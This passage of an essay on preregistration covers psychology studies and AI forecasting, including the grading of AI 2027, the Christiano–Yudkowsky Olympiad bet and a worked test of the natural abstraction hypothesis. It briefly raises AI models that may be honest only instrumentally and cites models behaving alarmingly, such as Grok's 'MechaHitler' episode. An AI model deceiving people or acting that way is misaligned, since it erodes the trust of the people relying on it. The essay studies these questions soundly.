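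In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) reported results from 36 laboratories, where 3,531 people took part in one of two procedures intended to tax self-control. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under the team's registered alternative, an effect of around 0.30. The ratio is only four because that alternative also gave some probability to much smaller effects. Someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the alternative a 20% chance.

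When the team ignored its own rules for excluding participants, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant. Even if it is real, an effect that small can't explain two decades of positive results from ordinary laboratories.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Chance that a random rested person does better than a random depleted one | Participants needed to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
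| 0.30 | 58% | about 350 |
| 0.08 | 52% | about 4,900 |
| 0.06 | 52% | about 8,700 |

The effect also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but Vohs and colleagues labelled this result as exploratory.

In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021), two other researchers reject the study as a test of ego depletion because they doubt that its tasks used up self-control and measured what was left. They apply this doubt about the derivation chain evenly, so they don't count the tasks as evidence for or against the idea. But if well-tested procedures chosen by leading proponents aren't valid, many of the older studies that supported ego depletion aren't evidence for it either. A proponent can still believe in the idea, but she has to either accept the new result as evidence against it or give up much of the old support.

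### Registering how much a prediction matters

INTREPID, another Templeton project, tries to deal with disputes about what a failed prediction means. Its three theorists registered a prediction for every experiment, along with their confidence in it. One of the theories holds that the contents of a person's consciousness change only through active inference, which roughly means choosing actions or shifts of attention to reduce uncertainty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a moving pattern makes a stationary target disappear from awareness. Participants either move their eyes to where the target was, or keep them still while the display moves to produce the same image on the retina. The theory predicts that the target will reappear sooner when participants move their eyes, and the team has agreed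 that finding no difference would be strong evidence against the theory.

The experiment doesn't test the theory's central claim, that nothing in experience changes without active inference. Active inference covers so much of what the brain does that stopping all of it might make a person unconscious. The team instead tests a weaker consequence, that reducing active inference should slow changes in experience. The two rival theories need extra assumptions to predict anything here, so they predict the same direction or no difference with less confidence. Suppose the theory gives earlier reappearance a probability of 90% and a rival gives it 60%. A success would then multiply the theory's odds against that rival by only 1.5, while a failure would multiply them by 0.25.

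The consortium plans to combine all the experiments in a single Bayesian analysis, and *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* adopts the same scheme. Robinson and colleagues were still collecting data in December 2025. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the two Cogitate theories in monkeys and mice. None of these plans has results yet, so the method of registered confidences has not been tried on a theorist whose predictions failed.

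The Cogitate rivals had ranked their predictions by importance but had not registered probabilities, and Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way to weigh the evidence. Probabilities would have made the missing second burst easier to interpret. Suppose a rival theory gave the burst a 10% chance of appearing. If Dehaene had given it 95%, its absence should multiply the odds of his theory against the rival by about 0.06. If he had given it 60%, because participants' minds might wander, the figure would be 0.44. He could then have cited mind-wandering afterwards without seeming to have thought of it only after seeing the result.

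## Commitments whose tests lie years away

The researchers who tested two theories of consciousness took five years to present results, even though they could run the experiment themselves. An alignment theorist may have to wait much longer, until someone else builds the system her claim is about. In psychology, a written commitment fixes what a researcher claimed, limits which analyses she can choose later, helps ensure that unwelcome results are reported, and lets critics examine the plan before there are results. A delay of five or twenty years weakens some of these functions much more than others.

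### What a long delay does

By the time a long-range prediction can be tested, people may no longer agree on what it means. Open Philanthropy's study of past predictions, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes one from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means access by thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 said that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. A theorist making a five-year prediction can avoid most of these problems by naming an existing test and the score she expects. If the prediction covers twenty years, she also has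 to say what the test is supposed to measure, because the test will probably go out of use.

Delay does more to weaken the limits a commitment places on later analysis. The psychologist in the peppermint tea example can plan her analysis in detail because she knows what her data will look like. A theorist writing about AI in 2045 doesn't know what tests will exist or who will run them, so she has to leave many choices open. By the time she can make them, she will have seen years of evidence and will know which choices favour her prediction. She can still specify the measure and the calculation for a claim to be tested in five years, but for a twenty-year claim she can do little more than name a judge and state the principles the judge should follow.

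Long delays also make it easy for unwelcome outcomes to go unreported. A registry preserves a prediction, but someone still has to check it. Open Philanthropy looked at some of the best-known long-range forecasting studies and found no sign that their authors or funders had ever checked the forecasts. Over twenty years a theorist may change fields, retire or die, and her critics may lose interest. Still, an institution that scheduled the check and set aside money for it could carry it out as well after twenty years as after five.

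Critics can examine a plan as soon as the theorist publishes it, so a wait of years for the test hardly reduces the value of their criticism. If they find that her prediction doesn't follow from her theory, she learns something even if nobody ever runs the test.

### Tests that never take place

A psychologist who preregisters a study usually runs it, but an alignment theorist's test depends on what AI companies decide to build. The test Ruthenis proposed, for example, requires AIs that still resemble language models, so nobody will be able to run it if developers switch to a different design first.

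A prediction can also depend on a condition that is never met. One forecasting study describes two hypothetical people in 1997 who are asked whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The second reverses the two numbers. Both forecasts come to 18%, so the overall outcome can't show who forecast better, although they disagree about both steps. The regime did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006. If both people had recorded the two steps, readers could have seen that the second was closer on the regime's survival and the first on the weapons. But if the regime had collapsed, nobody could have scored their forecasts of what it would do if it survived. An alignment theorist who predicts how a safety method will fail in highly agentic systems should likewise give one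 probability that anyone will build such systems and another that the method will fail in that way if they do.

The rewards for accuracy may come too late to matter. A young researcher needs a reputation within a few years, and a correct forecast about 2045 won't give her one by then. Traders have a similar problem. One thought the price in a prediction market about AI was too high and bet it down from 58% to 40%, then noted that the money would be locked up for years. Someone from the market's site suggested several remedies, including loans against long-term bets and a second market on the first one's price a few months later. The second market would pay out sooner, but traders could profit by predicting other people's opinions instead of the outcome.

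Nobody can collect on a bet after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem when they discussed whether the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano thought this much more likely than Yudkowsky did and was willing to bet on it, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. He suggested paying Yudkowsky if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before, though he disliked that the payout would come just before the end. A pessimist could instead take the money at the start and repay it with interest if people survive. That makes the bet fair, but onlookers still don't learn who was right in time to act on it.

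### How well long-range forecasters have done

Few people have made precise forecasts about events decades away and had them scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions.

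In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues reported a score for how well the forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't. A score of 1 means they rated every event that happened as more likely than every event that didn't, and guessing would score 0.5.

| | Within 5 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
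| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were almost as good as their 5-year ones. On average, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71% to 75% chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, while other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance, and it had not become a declared nuclear power by 2022. Specialists in border disputes predicted border changes no better than anyone else.

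These results show that long-range forecasting is possible for some subjects, but not that it works in general. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and the first round included only four specialists. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. Specialists also understand well the steps needed to build nuclear weapons, whereas borders change for many different reasons. A theorist predicting the behaviour of a new kind of AI has no known steps to follow and no past cases to count.

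Tetlock and colleagues want a question to be so clear that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant, but some of their own questions fell short. For instance, India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't declare itself a nuclear power until it carried out more tests in 1998, so people could disagree about its status in between. Scoring India as a declared power from the start made almost no difference to the results, but if a theory makes only a few predictions, one such dispute could decide the outcome.

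The scoring might never have happened. The acknowledgments thank Luke Muehlhauser for prodding and support "without whom this article might never have been written", and list new grants for the analysis. Tetlock still had the forecasts and still worked in the field, but a theorist can't count on both being true 25 years after making a prediction.

The 1997 group also made forecasts about nuclear war. On average, the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. None was used. The specialists had given this outcome a probability of 89% and the others 82%, a ratio of 1.09, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about which group understood the risk. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%. We therefore can't use the specialists' better record on nuclear weapons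 to judge how dangerous the century will be.

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose views about human extinction to trust. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long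 texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four independent tests, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than people had expected. If they count as a single surprise, the typical ratio is only about 3 to 1. Superforecasters did better on the climate questions. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions,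 the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. If accurate short-range forecasters don't tend towards either higher or lower estimates, a theorist who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores gains little support for a claim about superintelligence. She would first need to show that both predictions depend on the same theory.

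One of the tournament's questions dealt with a disputed term by naming a judge. It left AGI undefined and asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Naming a judge settles who decides, but forecasters still have to guess what Bostrom will count as AGI. Over a longer period, the question would also need a second judge in case the first became unavailable.

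### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that he and his colleagues saw value in working out a specific future even if it was improbable. In early 2026 he and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened.

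*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland, 2026) reports that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

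The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged them within categories such as revenue and computing power, then averaged the categories. If they had treated the 15 predictions separately, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. Lifland prefers the first method because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which he considers less informative about AI timelines. His reason is sensible, and he reports the alternatives, but he presents it as a judgement made during grading, not a rule set in 2025. The choice changes the dates in the scenario's main forecast, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence. At 65% of the expected pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, the same calculation gives roughly spring 2027 to mid-2028.

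Other grades depended on changes to the measures or to the graders' own estimates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a programming task AI can complete. On this measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the graders' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error. The graders also had to adjust for METR's revisions to its set of tasks. AI's effect on the speed of AI research got a low grade largely because the graders had lowered their estimate of its starting level. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, told a reader that a METR trial had persuaded them that their estimate for early 2025 was too high. In a similar reply on the blog Second Thoughts, they said they had changed their view of the level more than of the rate of growth. These problems all arose within a year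 of publication, although the forecasters had worked hard to be specific.

Lifland graded the vaguer predictions himself, quoting and commenting on passages from the scenario. He called some of them "fairly accurate" or "broadly accurate". In the scenario, programming agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Agents weren't used this way especially often, but people did let them work more independently, so he judged the prediction right in spirit. He gave no credit for some accurate statements because they were already true when the scenario appeared, and he acknowledged that its leading company had too large an advantage over its rivals. A reader who took "frequently updated" to mean that companies would retrain models every day or week gave the prediction containing that phrase only a B or B minus.

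Alignment was the hardest part to grade. *AI 2027* raised the question of whether a trained model would be honest for its own sake or only because honesty served some other goal, and the grading doesn't answer it. The scenario did predict that models would no longer behave as alarmingly without prompting as some had in 2023 and 2024. Lifland mentions Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, but isn't sure how much it should count because users had provoked some of the behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that the graders could check benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but that until something went wrong, nobody could grade a claim that a model was aligned. Most conceptual alignment claims have the same problem.

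Lifland was open about the misses, but readers still have to rely on the authors' view of what their own sentences meant. The same is true of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that forecast's accuracy and lists several misses, but it was written by one of his co-authors on AI 2027. An outside grader would have no conflict of interest but would still have to interpret vague predictions. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts by many people, rates this prediction mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate.

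### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed for years about how AI would develop. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, with large economic effects before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thinks a sudden jump is more likely. In late 2021 they looked for a question that they would answer differently and that would be settled soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

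*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives forecasts of whether an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under time limits like those for human contestants. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, though Christiano later said he would treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, with a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

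Readers criticised the plan immediately. One pointed out that the rule might select a problem that is hard for people but easy for a computer. Christiano agreed that this might well be right and estimated that it could push the chance above 4%. A former Olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest thought gold was much easier than the hardest problem, because a machine could already solve most geometry questions. Christiano received these comments three years before the outcome but did not change his forecasts.

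The wording still left room for dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of technical capability by the end of 2025, while the definition Christiano used required an AI built before that year's contest. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market based on the forecasts, shows Christiano trying to clear this up. Traders also argued over whether a new model would count if it won gold on the 2024 problems after that contest had ended. The original challenge required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, but Yudkowsky had set that condition aside because a company could have the ability and keep it secret. A separate bet, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, also dropped the condition and named an adjudicator.

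The Manifold market would resolve "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced results at gold-medal level. Commenters at first disagreed about whether the results met the exact terms, but Christiano confirmed that they counted and the market resolved "yes". The rule worked because Christiano, who had given the lower probability, was willing to concede.

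Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%, so the success favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by 0.16 / 0.08, or 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's by 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Someone who began by trusting them equally would now give Yudkowsky's forecast a 67% chance of being the better one, but a result without a gold would have raised Christiano's only to 52%. Yudkowsky had little to lose because he too expected that no AI would win gold. Christiano invited him to name a higher probability so that both could gain or lose more.

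Christiano also published how much the result would change his views. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff, in which AI advances very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. Because he gave an AI only an 8% chance of winning gold, consistency required a much smaller change if it didn't, with his probability of transformative AI by 2040 falling from 25% to about 24% and of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%. Few theorists have stated in advance how much a single result should change their minds, and doing so lets others check whether they follow through.

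He didn't think the result would settle the larger argument, and he described the forecast mostly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. In his view, the Olympiad had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. It was also weak evidence of how much companies would spend on economically important uses of AI. In a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, another participant asked whether an undiscovered algorithm might reason scientifically at a human level without enormous computing power, which a gold medal would not settle.

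One reader thought people should multiply the odds by only about 1.05 after a success and 1.005 after a failure, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. If both theories otherwise give gold the same 12% chance, then by the earlier calculation for a weak link, a ratio of 1.05 corresponds to a probability of about 7% that the forecasts reflect the larger theories. A probability of 50% would give a ratio of 1.4. Nobody recorded this probability beforehand, so each reader has to guess how much of the 2 to 1 ratio to apply to the dispute about AI development. By 2025 one commenter had lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

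The same gap between forecasts and theories affects other questions about AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people can agree on future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure.

### How many questions a dispute needs

A single result rarely decides between two theories, but the evidence from several independent ones multiplies. Suppose one view gives each of a series of outcomes a 70% chance, the other gives 50%, and the first view is right. Each outcome that occurs multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4, and each that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average gain from one question is

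0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) ≈ 0.082

Moving from even odds to 10 to 1 requires a total of ln(10), or about 2.30, which takes about 28 questions at an average of 0.082 per question. After 28 questions, the true view still has only a 53% chance of being ahead by 10 to 1 or more, and the false view has a 10% chance of being ahead.

The number depends heavily on how much the two views disagree.

| Chance of each outcome on the correct view | Chance on the other view | Questions needed on average for odds of 10 to 1 |
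|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 6 |
| 70% | 50% | about 28 |
| 60% | 50% | about 114 |
| 16% | 8% | about 67 |
| 8% | 16% | about 82 |
| 50% | 10% | about 5 |

Choosing between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasting would therefore take dozens of questions like the Olympiad one, and choosing between their theories would take many more. If a theory implies the 70% forecast only half the time and otherwise agrees with its rival's 50%, its overall forecast falls to 60%, and the number of questions needed rises from 28 to 114. If the predictions are conditional and only one condition in five is ever met, a theorist has to write 140 of them to get 28 results.

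Questions about AI are rarely independent, as the four benchmark results from 2022 to 2025 show. To estimate how many independent questions would provide the same evidence, a standard formula divides the number of questions, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of just 0.1, 28 questions provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones, and even a thousand would provide less than ten, so asking about another benchmark every month won't get around this limit.

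Theorists would do better to look for a few questions they strongly disagree about, on different subjects. The last row of the table uses an example from Tetlock and colleagues, who want rival schools to make such bets before a study begins. They think each side has so many "conceptual degrees of freedom" that it can explain away almost any result. So they propose that each side state how far the results would change its mind, and that reviewers watch for people who go back on their bets without offering a testable reason. The two sides would take turns nominating questions they expect the other to get wrong, so that neither could choose only easy ones.

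## A worked commitment for one conceptual claim

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, held workshops in 2020 and 2021 for experiments that researchers had planned but not yet run. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes these as small initiatives with few submissions and notes that AI venues don't require preregistration. In 2026 the strongest calls for it came from people who run psychology-style experiments on AI systems.

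### Plans for experiments on AI agents

One such experiment tests whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number just seen. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of it, varying the model, the prompt, the anchor and the treatment of outlying answers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. Because each version costs pennies and takes seconds, a researcher could try dozens and report only three models whose results agree.

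In Vaccaro's template, the researcher specifies the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings that control randomness, and a rule for handling malformed answers and refusals. She also discloses how many prompts and models she tried beforehand. If she plans to test whether a result holds across several models, she lists and reports all of them. She may adapt the design only by rules she has already written, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

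Two of the six objections Vaccaro answers matter most here. The first is that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that high costs used to discourage people from trying many versions, so cheap experiments need another restraint. The other objection is that anyone can rerun shared code. But the code reproduces only the version the author chose to publish, and few reviewers have the time or money to try others.

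The second is that a researcher can explore widely and then register whatever worked. The template's question about pilot tests helps only if she answers it honestly. Vaccaro is also too optimistic about psychology's record, citing van den Akker and colleagues among the evidence that preregistered studies report more null results, although their comparison found almost identical rates.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* is a forum proposal for a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication. It notes that some results may be dangerous to publish, a problem psychologists rarely face. A researcher who registers a study and then stays silent may reveal that she found something. The proposal also raises the concern that a failed project is uninformative if nobody knows how competently the team carried it out, and concludes that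 the registry probably isn't a good idea. Small grants for writing up negative results might achieve some of the benefit more cheaply.

### Registering a test on the next model

A researcher can't tune her experiment to a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) bases a protocol on this limit, for studies that use a language model to classify or generate data.

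1. The researcher develops her prompts and analysis on current models, trying as many versions as she likes.
2. She registers the final version, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply to any new release.
3. She waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. She runs the registered analysis on the first one and reports the result.

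To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, though presumably none were. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. They ran 11 versions of each task on 20 models and counted a version as p-hacked if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points.

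| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False effects found | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Carried over to the next model | 26% | 27% |
| False effects as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

The last row, calculated from their published results, helps explain the others. In the food diaries, a version that had produced a false effect was hardly more likely than other versions to produce one on the next model. Most of these effects were probably luck, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. In the peer reviews, false effects carried over about twice as often as they would by luck, so some prompts did bias more than one model. The protocol works well against lucky results but less well against a bias that successive models share.

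Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Of the seven versions that had produced a false effect on the previous model, one did so again on Grok 4.20. True effects held up on the new model about as well as they did when measured a second time on the same model. A researcher starting on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model.

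Waiting for a newer model without registering anything wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect with at least one version, and a researcher free to search through the versions would have found it.

### Who can vouch for the date

A plan protects readers only if they can trust its date. Many AI researchers keep their plans in a Git repository, which records each change to a set of files. But Git takes the date from the author's own computer, so she can set it to anything. If the repository is private, nobody else can tell when she wrote the plan or how many other plans she wrote.

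In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four preregistered studies of the prompts and code that surround a language model. They registered the fourth study on the Open Science Framework, but admit that the recorded times of their earlier plans had no independent confirmation. They also call the next-model protocol a stronger standard than their own, because a researcher can still tune preregistered rules to a model she already has.

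*Layered Mutability* (2026) admits the same problem with its time stamp and reports a second one. The registered rule clearly required an effect to pass a threshold in both families of models, but the program that evaluated the results accepted a single pass anywhere.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes a better arrangement. Its authors registered their protocol on the Open Science Framework in two parts, the second before they saw any confirmatory data. They included a hash of each important file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. Their program would not run unless it matched the registered version.

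A public repository is a reasonable middle course. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) used one to register predictions that ideas from physics would help shrink language models, and calls the time stamp "a record, not a gate". Lu also kept a permanent catalogue, in which 17 of 18 completed studies were negative. One registered check appeared to pass, with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.05 when Lu removed the filler text that had contaminated the data.

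### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is the main proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learning systems arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. If it is true, people may be able to find their own concepts inside an AI and check what it is thinking about. Otherwise, an AI could predict the world as well as people do while using concepts they can't understand.

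In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that supports part of this claim. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they can observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. The theorem uses two conditions.

- A latent satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything that two parts of the world have in common. Once someone knows how biased a die is, one set of rolls tells her nothing more about another set.
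- A latent satisfies redundancy if each part is enough to work it out. Almost any small patch of a picture of a bicycle might show the bicycle's colour.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is one, because each large region of the gas reveals it, and the regions are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's must contain Alice's.

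The reasoning is short. Call the two parts of the world *X*₁ and *X*₂. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from either part, so

*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Mediation makes *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent once Bob's latent is fixed. Then *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also independent, yet they are always equal. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's, and he could work hers out from his own.

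The converse holds too. Bob might use no concepts and take *X*₁ itself as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that his latent contains hers only if she can work hers out from *X*₁ alone, and the same goes for *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell also show that a version of the result holds when the conditions are only approximately true, as is usual in practice.

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks meet its conditions. As evidence that they do, Wentworth and Lorell point to work including *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that AI models converge on a shared model of reality as they improve. A rival explanation is that the similarities come from what the models' training has in common. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes that the training procedure and the objective (the task a model learns to do) determine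 which similarities appear reliably. A critic could sharpen this into the claim that changing the objective will greatly reduce what models share.

### From the theorem to a measurement

The two claims imply different results for a new image model trained on an objective unlike that of older ones. If the concepts come from the world, the new model should agree with a text model about as well as an older image model does, but if they come from the training, it should agree less. The theorist's prediction depends on four links, and the probabilities here are illustrative.

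| Link | How it could fail | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes contain natural latents, such as the kind of animal in a photograph | Natural latents don't always exist, even approximately | 90% |
| The models make similar enough predictions about the scenes | A text model has never seen a photograph | 80% |
| Each model's internal variables account for how the parts of a scene go together | A network may rely on many shortcuts instead | 80% |
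| Scenes that share a concept lie close together inside each model | Bob's latent may contain Alice's in a scrambled form | 70% |

If the links are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 40%. The last link is the weakest because the theorem guarantees only that someone could translate between the models, and doesn't constrain the distances inside them.

Researchers measure closeness with the list of numbers that a network produces for each input. They give a set of photographs to an image model and the matching captions to a text model. For each photograph they list its ten nearest neighbours in the image model, and then count how many of their captions are among the ten nearest neighbours of its own caption in the text model. This measure is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. With *n* photographs and *k* neighbours, two unrelated models would have an average overlap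 of

*k* / (*n* − 1)

With 1,001 photographs and ten neighbours, that is 1%.

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some popular measures, which compare all the inputs at once, give higher scores to wider networks even when the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is the same mistake as running many tests and publishing the best one.

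Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They take the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, written τ, and rescale the real score *s* as

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below τ. After this correction, the apparent convergence on the global measures largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. The models agreed about which scenes are similar, though not about how similar they are.

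Nearest-neighbour overlap is therefore the sensible measure, but it has also produced the most favourable results for the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with a global measure, and suggests that the choice of test data also affects the result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they use near or distant points. A theorist who picked both the measure and the photographs could choose a favourable design before registering anything, so her critic should have to approve both.

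### The commitment

Suppose a theorist who accepts the hypothesis writes the following document with a critic who doesn't. The people, dates, thresholds and probabilities are invented. The chance level and the correction method come from Gröger and colleagues, and the form of the eligibility rule comes from Thomas and colleagues.

| Element | What the document specifies | Finding from psychology that recommends it |
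|---|---|---|
| Claim | Different learning systems arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured | Szollosi and Donkin blame failed replications on theories that are easy to vary |
| Rival | Models share what their training has in common, so a new objective will reduce the agreement | Yaron could largely predict from a study's design which theory it would support |
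| Derivation chain | The four links, with a probability for each | In Oberauer and Lewandowsky's jumping example, a registered prediction can succeed and say little about the theory |
| Probability of success | Theorist 54%, critic 30% | The Cogitate rivals gave no probabilities, so nobody could say how much the missing second burst should count |
| Eligible models | The first image model released after registration that has downloadable weights, learned without text, has an objective outside the attached list of older ones, and matches the older model on a named recognition test | Claesen and colleagues found undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants in 12 of 27 studies |
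| Measure | Corrected neighbour overlap with a named text model, averaged over two sets of 1,001 photographs | In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, choosing between two related outcomes nearly doubled the false positives |
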